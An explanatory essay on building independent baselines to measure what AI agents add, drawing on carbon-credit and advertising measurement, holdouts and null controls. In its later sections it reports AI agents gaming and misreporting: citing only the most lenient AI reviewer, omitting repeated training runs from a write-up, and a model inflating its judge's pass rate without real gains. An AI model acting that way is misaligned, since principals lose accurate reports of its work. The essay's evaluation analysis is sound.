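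The redactions matter because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to reaching a particular rate of progress. According to Cotra, the threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause of the increase. The fastest sustained rate is a higher baseline than the average over that earlier period. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" it.

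In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speedup above two plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not have known how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

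### Paying only when the AI succeeds

A company that buys an AI system may try to avoid these estimates by paying only for results. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has begun offering this to some major customers for tasks such as customer support. Salesforce and other sellers are trying similar pricing.

The main advantage of paying per resolution is that the seller bears more of the risk of failure. Suppose a company expects an AI system to resolve 600 of every 1,000 support requests. It could pay $0.60 per request or $1 per resolution, and either would cost $600. If the system resolves only 200, the first contract still costs $600 and the second costs $200. The seller usually knows more about how well its system works, so its willingness to accept the second contract gives the buyer some evidence that the system works,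 much as a warranty does. The second contract also gives the seller a reason to fix failures.

But the contract has to define "resolved" and specify who decides. Customers often leave a chat without saying whether it helped. If the seller can count their silence as success, it gets paid for people who gave up and has an incentive to make human agents hard to reach. If only a customer's confirmation counts, the seller earns nothing from satisfied people who don't reply. A waiting period catches customers who come back with the same problem, but not those who take their business elsewhere.

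Even a perfect definition of a resolution doesn't measure how many resolutions the AI caused. Charging a fixed price per resolution counts each one as value added, as though no customer would have solved the problem without the AI. Suppose the seller bills for 600 resolutions at $1 each, including 100 customers who had given up. Of the 500 real resolutions, 200 would have happened anyway because those customers would have found the answer on the company's help pages. The AI added 300 resolutions, so the company paid $2 for each. Of the 300 excess resolutions on the bill, 100 come from counting customers who gave up as resolved, and 200 from assuming that no customer would have solved the problem without the AI.

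An estimate of zero resolutions can be close to the truth, for example at night, when a company has no staff working and customers need help at once. During the day, employees might have resolved all 500 cases themselves, in which case the AI added no resolutions but saved them time. If each case would have taken $4 of staff time, the company saved $2,000 and paid $600, before counting the harm to the 100 customers who gave up. The contract was a good one because it saved staff time, which the number of resolutions does not measure.

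A single price also rewards the seller for concentrating on easy cases, such as forgotten passwords, which customers or existing software could often have handled. A buyer who knows how many cases would have been resolved anyway, perhaps from a holdout, can negotiate a lower price. Without that figure, the buyer can't tell whether $1 is a good price for a success, even though it isn't paying for admitted failures.

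## What changed when outsiders rebuilt the baseline: forest carbon credits and online advertising

Sellers of forest carbon credits and online adverts also charge for results, and both have long supplied the baselines used to measure those results. When outside researchers rebuilt the baselines, most of the reported gain usually disappeared. The researchers could test their new baselines with experiments in advertising but mostly not in forestry, where people still argue over how much of the gain was real.

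### How a forest project earns credits

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide removed from the air or kept out of it. Forest projects earn credits by protecting trees that someone would otherwise have cleared, under an approach called REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). Companies buy the credits to offset their emissions.

Under the rules for the first generation of projects, the developer chose a "reference area" of supposedly similar forest, measured how fast people had been clearing it, and used that history to forecast clearing on the project's land. This forecast was the baseline, and it usually stayed fixed for ten years. The project earned credits for the gap between the forecast and actual clearing.

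Suppose a baseline predicts that people will clear 1,000 hectares a year, and they clear 200. At 300 tonnes a hectare, the project earns 240,000 credits for saving 800 hectares. If people would have cleared only 300 hectares without the project, it saved 100 and should earn only 30,000. A satellite image can confirm that people cleared 200 hectares, but the extra 210,000 credits come from the baseline's overestimate.

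Few people in the market had a reason to object to a project's baseline. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* that developers hire their own auditors and that standard-setting bodies typically collect a fee for each credit. The auditors check whether a project followed the rules, not whether the rules produce a sensible baseline.

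### Six credits in a hundred

Thales West, a former REDD+ developer and auditor, led the best-known attempt to replace these baselines. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues studied projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. For each site, they looked for unprotected areas of the same size in the same country and combined them into a synthetic control, a mix that had lost forest at the same rate as the site before the project began. They used the later clearing in that mix as the baseline.

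A forecast cannot allow for later changes, but those changes also affect a comparison area. In Brazil, for example, the government sharply reduced deforestation after 2004. Developers based their forecasts on the earlier, higher rates, so they probably took credit for some of the government's reduction.

Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports on a study by West and colleagues in *Science*. They examined 26 sites and found enough public information on 18 to recalculate the credits. The developers' baselines would have allowed those 18 projects about 89 million credits, but only about 5.4 million (6.1%) matched a real reduction. More than 60 million would have come from projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation.

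### The dispute over the comparison areas

Verra, which runs the largest certification programme and had approved the developers' methods, rejected the findings. It argued that synthetic controls miss "site-specific drivers of deforestation", such as a threat to one valley but not the next.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, examined the comparison areas. One Congolese project protects dense rainforest, but three of its four comparison areas are mostly savanna, and the fourth is over 600 km away. The whole project lay inside a logging concession and existed to keep loggers from using it, while none of the comparison areas had any concession land. West and colleagues had also left out distance to roads, which earlier research had found to be the most important predictor of clearing.

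The results also depended on how the comparison areas were chosen. West and colleagues had favoured areas whose surroundings were losing forest at a similar rate to the project's surroundings. When Mitchard and colleagues dropped that criterion, the results reversed for seven sites. One Colombian project had shown 7,000 hectares less clearing than its comparison, but now showed 2,500 hectares more.

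Another objection concerned the satellite map. Suppose the map detects a share d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share f of standing forest as cleared. If both shares are the same in the project and its comparison area, then:

measured difference = true difference × (d − f)

In wet tropical forest, Mitchard and colleagues put d at 0.83 and f at 0.002, so the map would understate a project's effect by 17%. For a drier part of Africa they used 0.19 and 0.08, so the map would understate the effect by 89%. But correcting the African results by that much would mean the projects had saved more forest than their developers predicted would be lost without the projects, so the error rates for the wider region probably don't fit these forests.

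Mitchard and colleagues also found two arithmetic mistakes. West and colleagues had compared their estimates with the credits developers expected before the projects began, instead of the smaller number issued, and had used the wrong totals to convert hectares to tonnes. Correcting both raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, and adding the wet-forest correction for the map would bring it to about 12%. The suitability of the comparison areas is therefore the more serious question, because no simple correction can fix a bad match.

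Several of the critics had a stake in the outcome. Mitchard works for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and a co-author sat on an advisory group at Verra. Readers can still check their examples, and the savanna example shows a real flaw.

In their 2025 article, West and colleagues concede that estimates made after the event can be sensitive to the choice of method and that no single method is definitive. In response to the complaint about local drivers of deforestation, they argue that the developers' baselines ignored these drivers too, because developers almost always built the baselines from satellite images without consulting local people.

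### Later estimates

Researchers have tested the two main objections. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), including West, checked whether independent maps show less clearing than the developers' own. Across 36 projects, a European Union map showed a median loss of 0.26% of the forest a year inside the project boundaries, compared with 0.17% in the developers' reports. That counts against the general claim that global maps miss clearing. But West and colleagues used a different map in 2023, so the result does not show that theirs was accurate. The developers' documents also did not allow the same check in the reference areas.

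Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how powerful an unmeasured local driver of deforestation would have to be to make the developers' figures right. The most powerful driver they could measure was travel time to the nearest town. Of 23 projects, five had already claimed less than the independent estimate. An unmeasured driver as powerful as travel time would justify the claims of five more, and one twice as powerful would justify another five. One three times as powerful would still leave six projects with inflated claims.

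Local knowledge could therefore vindicate some projects, but it could vindicate the market as a whole only if developers had found strong threats that researchers missed nearly everywhere. The test also provides little evidence about Africa, because 33 of the 36 projects in the main analysis were in the Americas.

In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of the researchers works, 19% of the projects met their reported targets. The 48 projects with public credit data had issued up to 228 million credits by the end of 2022, of which about 35 million probably represented real reductions.

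| Estimate | Projects | What the researchers compared | Claim as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2023 | 18 | Credits the baselines allowed | 16 |
| Tang and colleagues | 48 | Credits issued | 6.5 |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | Forest saved, pooled from six analyses | 10.7 |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 23 | Forest saved | 3.9 |

The multiples cover different projects and years, and they are not independent, because Swinfield and colleagues pooled results from the other three teams. They still differ by a factor of four, so nobody should treat any one of them as the true rate. In all four, the claims far exceed the estimates.

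A few projects dominate the totals. When Swinfield and colleagues left out the nine that had issued the most credits, the multiple fell from 10.7 to about 4. They also found that 36 of the 44 projects had less clearing than their comparison areas, although only 12 of those reductions were statistically significant. A project can therefore reduce clearing and still sell several times as many credits as that reduction justifies.

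### Where the excess came from

Swinfield and colleagues had enough information on 17 projects to replace one part of the calculation at a time. The independent estimate for the median project was 0.18% of its forest saved a year, while the developers claimed 0.95%.

Using the developers' figures for clearing inside the project raised the estimate slightly, to 0.20%. Using their reference areas raised it to 0.64%. These areas tended to be easier to reach than the projects. One Peruvian project's reference area was beside it but averaged 14 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, compared with 25 hours for the project. Allowing for the developers' maps, which recorded less clearing, lowered the estimate to 0.35%. Swinfield and colleagues attribute the remaining rise, from 0.35% to 0.95%, to the forecasting models, though the split between these causes is rough because there were so few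 projects.

Developers could also choose among four approved forecasting methods, each of which left them further choices. Swinfield and colleagues found that for most projects, another approved method, or the same one with different settings, could have given a more believable baseline. Some developers may have inflated their baselines on purpose, while others may have trusted an alarming trend.

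### Verra's assigned baselines

In November 2023 Verra released a new method, VM0048, that stops developers from choosing their own reference area. Verra's contractors measure past clearing across a whole jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, and map where future clearing is most likely. Verra then uses the map to divide up the expected clearing, and each project receives the share that falls on its land. *VM0048 after two years*, by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, compares this to slicing a single pie. Developers can no longer each assume that the region's worst clearing would have happened in their own forest, because the shares cannot add up to more than the region's total.

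Suppose people have been clearing 10,000 hectares a year in a state, and the map puts 2% of the risk on one project. The project's baseline is then 200 hectares, regardless of the developer's preference. But if a fall in beef prices halves clearing across the state, a fair baseline would be 100 hectares, while the assigned one stays at 200. Swinfield and colleagues cite research in which such forecasts differed by as much as 100% from what later happened in jurisdictions without a programme. They recommend issuing credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected land over the same years.

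The contractors have no direct stake in how many credits a project earns, which is an improvement. One of them is Space Intelligence, Mitchard's company, according to a Verra notice reposted by Decarbonfuse. The change has been slow to take effect. In April 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* said the old methods had largely been phased out but their replacements were not yet fully in use.

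### Sales that follow an advert

An advertising platform usually reports how many people bought something after seeing or clicking an advert. Crediting the advert with all of those sales sets the baseline at zero, as if nobody would have bought without it. Charging for every resolved support request makes the same error, but it can be worse in advertising because platforms try to show adverts to the people most likely to buy.

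Suppose a platform picks 100,000 people to see a shop's advert, and 2,000 of them buy. Among 100,000 people it did not pick, 1,000 buy. The platform also withholds the advert from a random 100,000 of the people it would have picked, and 1,900 of them still buy. The advert therefore caused 100 sales. A report that counts every buyer shows 2,000 sales from the advert, and one that uses the people the platform did not pick as its baseline shows 1,000.

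The online marketplace eBay ran this kind of test on its own advertising spending, as *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes. eBay had been paying search engines to show its adverts to people who searched for "eBay". In 2012 it stopped doing so on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but continued on Google, which served as the comparison. Clicks on eBay's unpaid search results replaced 99.5% of the lost advert clicks.

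Adverts shown on searches that did not mention eBay, such as searches for a product, seemed more likely to bring in new customers. eBay switched these adverts off on Google for about two months in randomly chosen American regions. Sales there fell by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from chance. A conventional analysis of spending and sales had implied a return of more than 4,000%, but the estimate from the experiment was −63%. The adverts did influence new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks from regular customers who would have bought anyway.

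Nearly everyone already knew about eBay, so a little-known shop might gain far more from the same adverts. The experiment also measured sales over weeks rather than years.

### Whether better statistics can replace the experiment

In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) tested whether a platform's extensive user data could make up for the lack of a randomised control group. They used 15 randomised trials at Facebook, covering about 500 million observations of users. For each campaign, they set the random control group aside, compared people who saw the advert with similar people who did not, and checked the resulting estimate against the trial. In half of the studies, every method they tried misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of about three.

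Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 trials and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They tried two methods, matching and double machine learning. Matching compares people who had similar estimated chances of seeing the advert. Double machine learning uses flexible models to predict who sees the advert and who buys, then looks for an effect in what the predictions leave unexplained.

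| Outcome | Median increase in the trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even with the better method, the typical effect on final steps looked almost five times as large as it was. Some of the researchers worked for Facebook, which had little to gain from showing that its adverts did less than the usual analysis suggested.

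These results also bear on the forest estimates, for which researchers match land on a handful of variables, such as slope, elevation and travel time. At Facebook, even 5,000 variables were not enough. Forests may be easier, since no algorithm picks each hectare according to what happened there the day before, as ad systems pick users by their recent browsing. But the Facebook results show that an outsider with good data and no wish to flatter anyone can still be badly wrong.

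### Systems that buy the adverts and measure the effect

Advertisers increasingly delegate their campaigns to automated systems such as Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+. The advertiser sets a budget and a goal. The system chooses who sees which advert, then reports the gain among those same people.

Targeting can spoil even a comparison that looks like an experiment. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, examined the tools platforms offer for comparing adverts. The platform splits users at random, but then shows each advert to the people in its half who seem most likely to respond to it. If one advert for a car stresses safety and the other speed, parents may see the first and young drivers the second. A higher response to the first could come from the message or from the audience. The advertiser learns which combination of advert and targeting did better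 on that platform, but not which message would do better without that targeting, such as on a billboard.

Withholding a whole campaign from a random group avoids this problem, because the comparison covers the targeting and the message together. In 2025 Meta also introduced "incremental attribution", which uses a model to predict which sales its adverts caused and steers the adverts towards such sales. That is a better goal than reaching people who would have bought anyway. But Meta both sells the adverts and builds the model of what would have happened without them, so the baseline is not independent. An advertiser can check it the way eBay did, by switching the adverts off in some regions and looking at its own sales records.

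### Cheap trials and costly ones

Forest carbon developers and advertising platforms overstate their results because their baselines don't account for how they, or their algorithms, chose the forest or the audience. Developers tend to protect forest that was in little danger, and platforms tend to show ads to people who were already about to buy.

An advertiser that pays for sales it would have made anyway loses money, so it has a reason to check whether its ads work. But a company that buys carbon credits representing no real reduction can still subtract them from its emissions on paper, and most of the harm falls on other people. That is starting to change. According to West and colleagues' 2025 article, courts in several countries have ruled that calling a product carbon-neutral because of offsets broke consumer law.

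The two fields differ even more in how easily they can run a randomized experiment. A platform can withhold an advert from a million random people and measure its effect within weeks, at the cost of a few lost sales. A forest project is a single large site that needs years of work and the consent of the people who live there, so nobody can randomly assign projects to a few hundred sites.

Randomised trials of forest protection are possible on a smaller scale. *Cash for Carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) studied a programme in Uganda that offered landowners in 60 of 121 villages, chosen at random, payments to leave their trees standing. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others. The payments roughly halved the loss, and the researchers could measure this without forecasting deforestation or searching for similar forest elsewhere.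 But this is an average effect, so it does not show how many credits a single forest has earned.

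## Ways to build a baseline the agent does not control

A principal who delegates many similar tasks to an AI agent can often run a randomised trial like the one in Uganda. The principal needs another design for a single large task or a system that the whole organisation uses at once.

### Randomised holdouts

A principal who withholds the agent from randomly chosen cases can estimate its average value added with one subtraction:

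estimated value added = average outcome with the agent − average outcome in the holdout

Only chance and the agent can make the two groups differ, so the principal needs enough cases to tell them apart. A common rule is:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ² cases in each group

δ is the smallest gain the principal wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome from case to case. With n cases in each group, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives slightly less than 16σ²/δ². When each case either succeeds or fails, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate.

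If people succeed at a task 60% of the time, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 384 cases per group. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9,600, because a gain one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many cases.

The main drawback of withholding the agent is that some of the withheld work would have gone better with it. A smaller gain takes more withheld cases to detect, so measuring it loses more successes. Withholding the agent from 384 cases loses about 38 successes if it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, while withholding it from 9,600 cases loses about 192 if it adds 2 points. The principal can shrink the holdout by using the agent on far more cases than are withheld. With a very large agent group, a holdout of about 192 cases is enough to detect the 10-point gain.

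Financial returns are harder to measure than success rates because a few large purchases can dominate the total. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 advertising experiments with US retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser whose estimated return was zero could not rule out having lost or gained nearly half of what it spent.

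An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical campaign. The campaign costs 14 cents a person, and the advertiser keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so the adverts must raise sales by 35 cents a person to return 25%. Sales average $7 a person over the period, with a standard deviation of $75. By the rule above, the advertiser needs about 735,000 people per group to distinguish that increase from no effect. To distinguish a 25% return from breaking even, it must detect a difference of 7 cents a person, which requires about 18 million people per group.

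Small experiments also tend to overstate the effects they detect. With 200,000 people split evenly, Lewis and Rao calculate that this profitable campaign would fail the test about three times in four. When it passed, the estimate would be at least 1.6 times the true effect, because no smaller estimate could pass. A principal who hears only about the holdouts that passed will therefore overrate the agent, even if every experiment was sound.

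Adjusting for past records can reduce the noise. If customers' earlier spending has a correlation of 0.7 with their current spending, this roughly halves the number of cases needed.

A holdout fails if people drop cases after learning which group the cases are in, as some of METR's developers did when they could not use AI. The principal should count every case in its assigned group, including those the agent gave up on or passed to a person. The comparison also assumes the agent does not affect the holdout cases. If the agent takes over most of the staff's other work, they have more time than usual for the holdout cases, which makes the agent look less valuable than it is. If it buys up the cheapest stock, the clerk has to pay more than usual for what is left, which makes the agent look more valuable than it is.

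### Parallel runs

A company that places one large order a year has too few orders to randomise, but it can give the same task to two agents, or to an agent and a professional, and compare the results. This roughly doubles the cost, and the company learns only how the agent compares with that particular alternative.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) ran four copies of the same market. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded on their behalf without consulting them. The employees exchanged real goods according to the results of one copy. In two of the other three, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

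The same broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Across items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals. But they rated their deals about as fair as people represented by Haiku did. Of the 28 surveyed participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Without the parallel markets, someone represented by Haiku would have had little reason to suspect that their agent was weaker.

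However, the buyer pays the seller's extra $2.68, so the price advantage is not a gain for the market as a whole, and most of it disappears if both sides switch to Opus. The additional deals may be a real gain, since both sides wanted the trade. The experiment also doesn't show whether either model did better than the employees would have done by haggling themselves.

#### A professional's work as the baseline

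In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison for freelance work. They collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

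The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The professionals' work has stayed the same, but by mid-2026 the testers were giving agents better software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised drafts, so better models explain only part of the rise.

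Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tested it on two newer ones. The AI judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, while human judges passed them on 6.3% and 8.3%. The AI judge ranked the models well, so it could still help a principal choose between agents, but it could not establish whether an agent's work was good enough to use. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of its 3D model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could discover only by opening the file.

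The baseline may be unusually strong because the freelancers supplied samples of their own past work and probably chose good ones. The projects also leave out work that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

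A pass rate also doesn't measure how much money a client would save, so Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much the total cost of the projects falls if each client uses the cheapest option that succeeds, human or AI. This calculation leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose an agent costs $50 per attempt, a professional charges $200, and the agent succeeds 15.8% of the time. By this measure, the client saves $150 on 15.8% of projects, or about $24 a project on average. But a client who tries the agent first pays $50 every time and still needs the professional for the other 84.2% of projects. The average cost is then about $218 a project, $18 more than hiring the professional straight away. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same client would save about $33 a project, before counting the time spent checking the agent's work.

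#### Shadow evaluations

A research question has no standard answer to compare with, and an agent can look up published work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues avoided both problems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and had the papers' authors grade the results. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power.

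The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents abandoned those ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agents completed nearly all the engineering without help.

Another way to judge AI research is to submit it to a conference without telling the reviewers that an AI wrote it. But when the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that get in. Shadow evaluations prevent this if the researchers report every run.

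The reviewers were not neutral, though. They knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. They had also spent months on the questions and used far more computing power, so the comparison does not show what a human researcher could have done in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that neither agent spent half of its model budget, and that the main faults were in judgment rather than the amount of work. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, although it used up its model budget in just over two days.

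The study in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) used only two papers, a very small sample, and newer models have since appeared. Some of the researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand, and the median estimate of the chance of acceptance was 30%. Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like to have people who disagree with them on the core team in future.

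The agents also had their own AI reviewers. One reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts, while the agents' built-in reviewer never accepted any. Both agents cited the lenient verdict in their final reports. If the principals had relied on those reports, they would have received the most flattering of the available judgments.

### Synthetic controls

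Sometimes an agent is already at work in one place and no one can run the task twice. West and colleagues used synthetic controls to deal with this for forests, and a chain of shops could do so after giving an AI ordering system to one of them. The baseline is a weighted average of the other shops:

baseline in period t = w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + w_J Y_Jₜ

Here Yⱼₜ is the outcome in shop j, and the weights are all zero or more and add up to 1. The analyst chooses the weights that bring this average as close as possible to the first shop's results before the system arrived, usually by minimising the squared differences. The weights then stay fixed, and any later gap between the first shop's results and the average is the estimated effect.

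| Tonnes of food thrown away | Two quarters before | One quarter before | First quarter with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with the system | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Shop B | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| Shop C | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Half of B plus half of C | 10 | 13 | 15 |

The shop's waste was one tonne lower than in its own previous quarter, but three tonnes lower than the synthetic control, because waste rose at the other two shops. Unlike a holdout, this method gives an estimate for one particular shop, and it takes little extra work if the chain already keeps the records.

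Two quarters are far too few in practice, because with many shops and few periods, some mix will match the past by chance and then diverge. A close match over several years is more convincing. No mix can match a shop that always wastes more than all the others, since an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

The analyst can test the method by pretending that each of the other shops received the system and calculating the gap each time. If the system was equally likely to go to any shop, the shop that actually received it would have the largest gap of 20 by chance 5% of the time. In a chain with only ten shops, that probability can't be lower than 10%.

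The method assumes that nothing else changed at the shop. If the chain chose that shop for the pilot because it had just hired an energetic manager, the AI system will get credit for the manager's work. The result also depends on who chooses the comparison shops, as it did in the dispute over forest credits. The principal should fix the list of shops and the method before seeing the later results, and not let the agent's supplier choose either.

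### Null controls

Some AI systems propose changes to themselves, test each one and keep those that score better. Their developers usually compare the final score with the starting score, but the difference includes any gain from keeping changes that scored well by luck. A null control measures that gain by running the same process when no real improvement is possible, for example with useless proposals or with test scores shuffled among the proposals.

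Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how many proposals a system will accept if every proposal is exactly as good as the original and the errors in their scores are independent. The system accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the current best. After N proposals, it will have accepted an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1), which is 2.9 after 25 proposals, 4.2 after 99 and 6.5 after 1,000. If the errors are normally distributed, the reported gain is the expected maximum of N + 1 errors. The same kind of selection occurs when an agent picks the most flattering of several baselines.

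If an agent solves half of all tasks, its score on a test of 400 tasks has a standard error of 2.5 points. After 99 worthless proposals, it will have accepted about four as improvements and its score will have risen by 6.3 points on average, so a chart of its scores would show steady progress.

Shared errors would make the real figure smaller. A null run accounts for this automatically because it uses the same tasks and the same rule for accepting changes. Replaying a research agent on fresh samples of data also measures selection directly, but it corrects only a single finding, while a null run covers the whole search.

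However, subtracting the null gain from the reported gain can understate the real improvement. Suppose the proposals also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The best of about 100 will then score roughly 8.9 points above the start, of which 4.4 are real. Subtracting the null run's 6.3 points leaves only 2.6, because luck has less effect on which proposal is chosen when some really are better. The null run shows whether selection alone could explain the gain. To measure the real gain, the principal should test the final version on new tasks.

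A null run can also fail to expose a gain that comes from fooling the judge. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained on its own judge's verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on a hidden test stayed at 20%. A null run with shuffled verdicts would have given the model nothing to exploit, so it would probably have shown little gain, and the false progress would have looked real by comparison.

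Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, posted up to October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that improvements help the system make further ones. Only 17 (19%) reported a null control. Just over a fifth ran the whole process at least twice and tested the results separately. An AI assistant did much of the coding of the studies. In a small random sample that people had checked, the share with null controls was higher, at 28%. The audit covers only what researchers reported, so some may have run controls they did not mention.

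A null control requires another full run that everyone hopes will find nothing, which helps explain the gap. The control matters most when a system tries many proposals, and a system that tries only three and passes a fresh test has little need for it.

To test a claim that a system has become better at improving AI, researchers need to use the system's earlier version as the baseline. They give both versions the same starting point and budget, then compare what they produce. In one test, of MetaRSI, the updated version added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In another, two versions finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a system had become better at improving AI made this comparison with matched budgets.

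### Difference rewards

When many agents work together, the principal may see only the team's result. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied how groups of learning agents can serve a common goal, developed a way to score each one:

D = G(z) − G(z with agent i replaced by a default)

Here z is everything the agents did, and G(z) is the team's result. The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so with the others' actions fixed, agent i can raise its own score only by raising the team's result. The subtraction also removes noise from the other agents. If 100 agents make separate contributions that vary equally and independently, the standard deviation of the team's total is ten times that of any one contribution, while D varies only with agent i's contribution.

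In a simulation, the designer can calculate D exactly by running the second case. A company can't rerun the same week, so it has to estimate what the team would have done, perhaps from a holdout.

The score also depends on the default. Suppose an AI agent in a customer service team receives 400 requests and resolves 300.

| Who would have handled the requests instead | Resolved without the agent | The agent's score |
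|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 300 |
| The company's old chatbot | 180 | 120 |
| Staff with time to spare | 310 | −10 |

Assuming that nobody would do the work without the agent is simple, but it makes every busy agent look valuable. Billing for every resolution has the same fault when it assumes that no customer would have solved the problem alone. The principal, not the agent's supplier, should set the baseline by asking what would happen without the agent.

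Even with a sensible default, the scores do not divide the credit among the agents. If two agents find the same security hole, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. A principal who dismissed both would miss the hole. If three agents are each essential to a $1,000 result and the default is to replace each with nobody, each scores $1,000, and bonuses equal to the scores would cost three times what the team earned. The formula suits decisions about whether to keep one agent while the rest stay. It assumes that the others would carry on as before, but real colleagues usually rearrange their work when someone leaves.

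### Commitments, logs and spot checks

A principal with no second group to compare can still limit the agent's choice of baseline. Before work starts, the principal and agent can write down the baseline, its data source and the date on which they will read it. This takes almost no effort and stops the agent from switching baselines after a bad year, but it does not remove a known bias.

The next step is a register that lists every run, including those the agent abandons. A principal can use the number of runs to estimate how much of the best result is luck. The register works only if the agent does not maintain it. A computing platform can add an entry when a run begins, before anyone knows the result, and the principal can check the entries against the bill for computing time. Such a register would have listed the repeated training runs that GPT-5.6 Sol left out of its InnovationEval write-up.

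A log records what happened within each run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe what a complete one contains:

- the instructions, tools and settings the agent started with
- each step of its work, including its reasoning, its actions and any error messages
- the final answer, along with what the grader saw, the marking rules and the verdict

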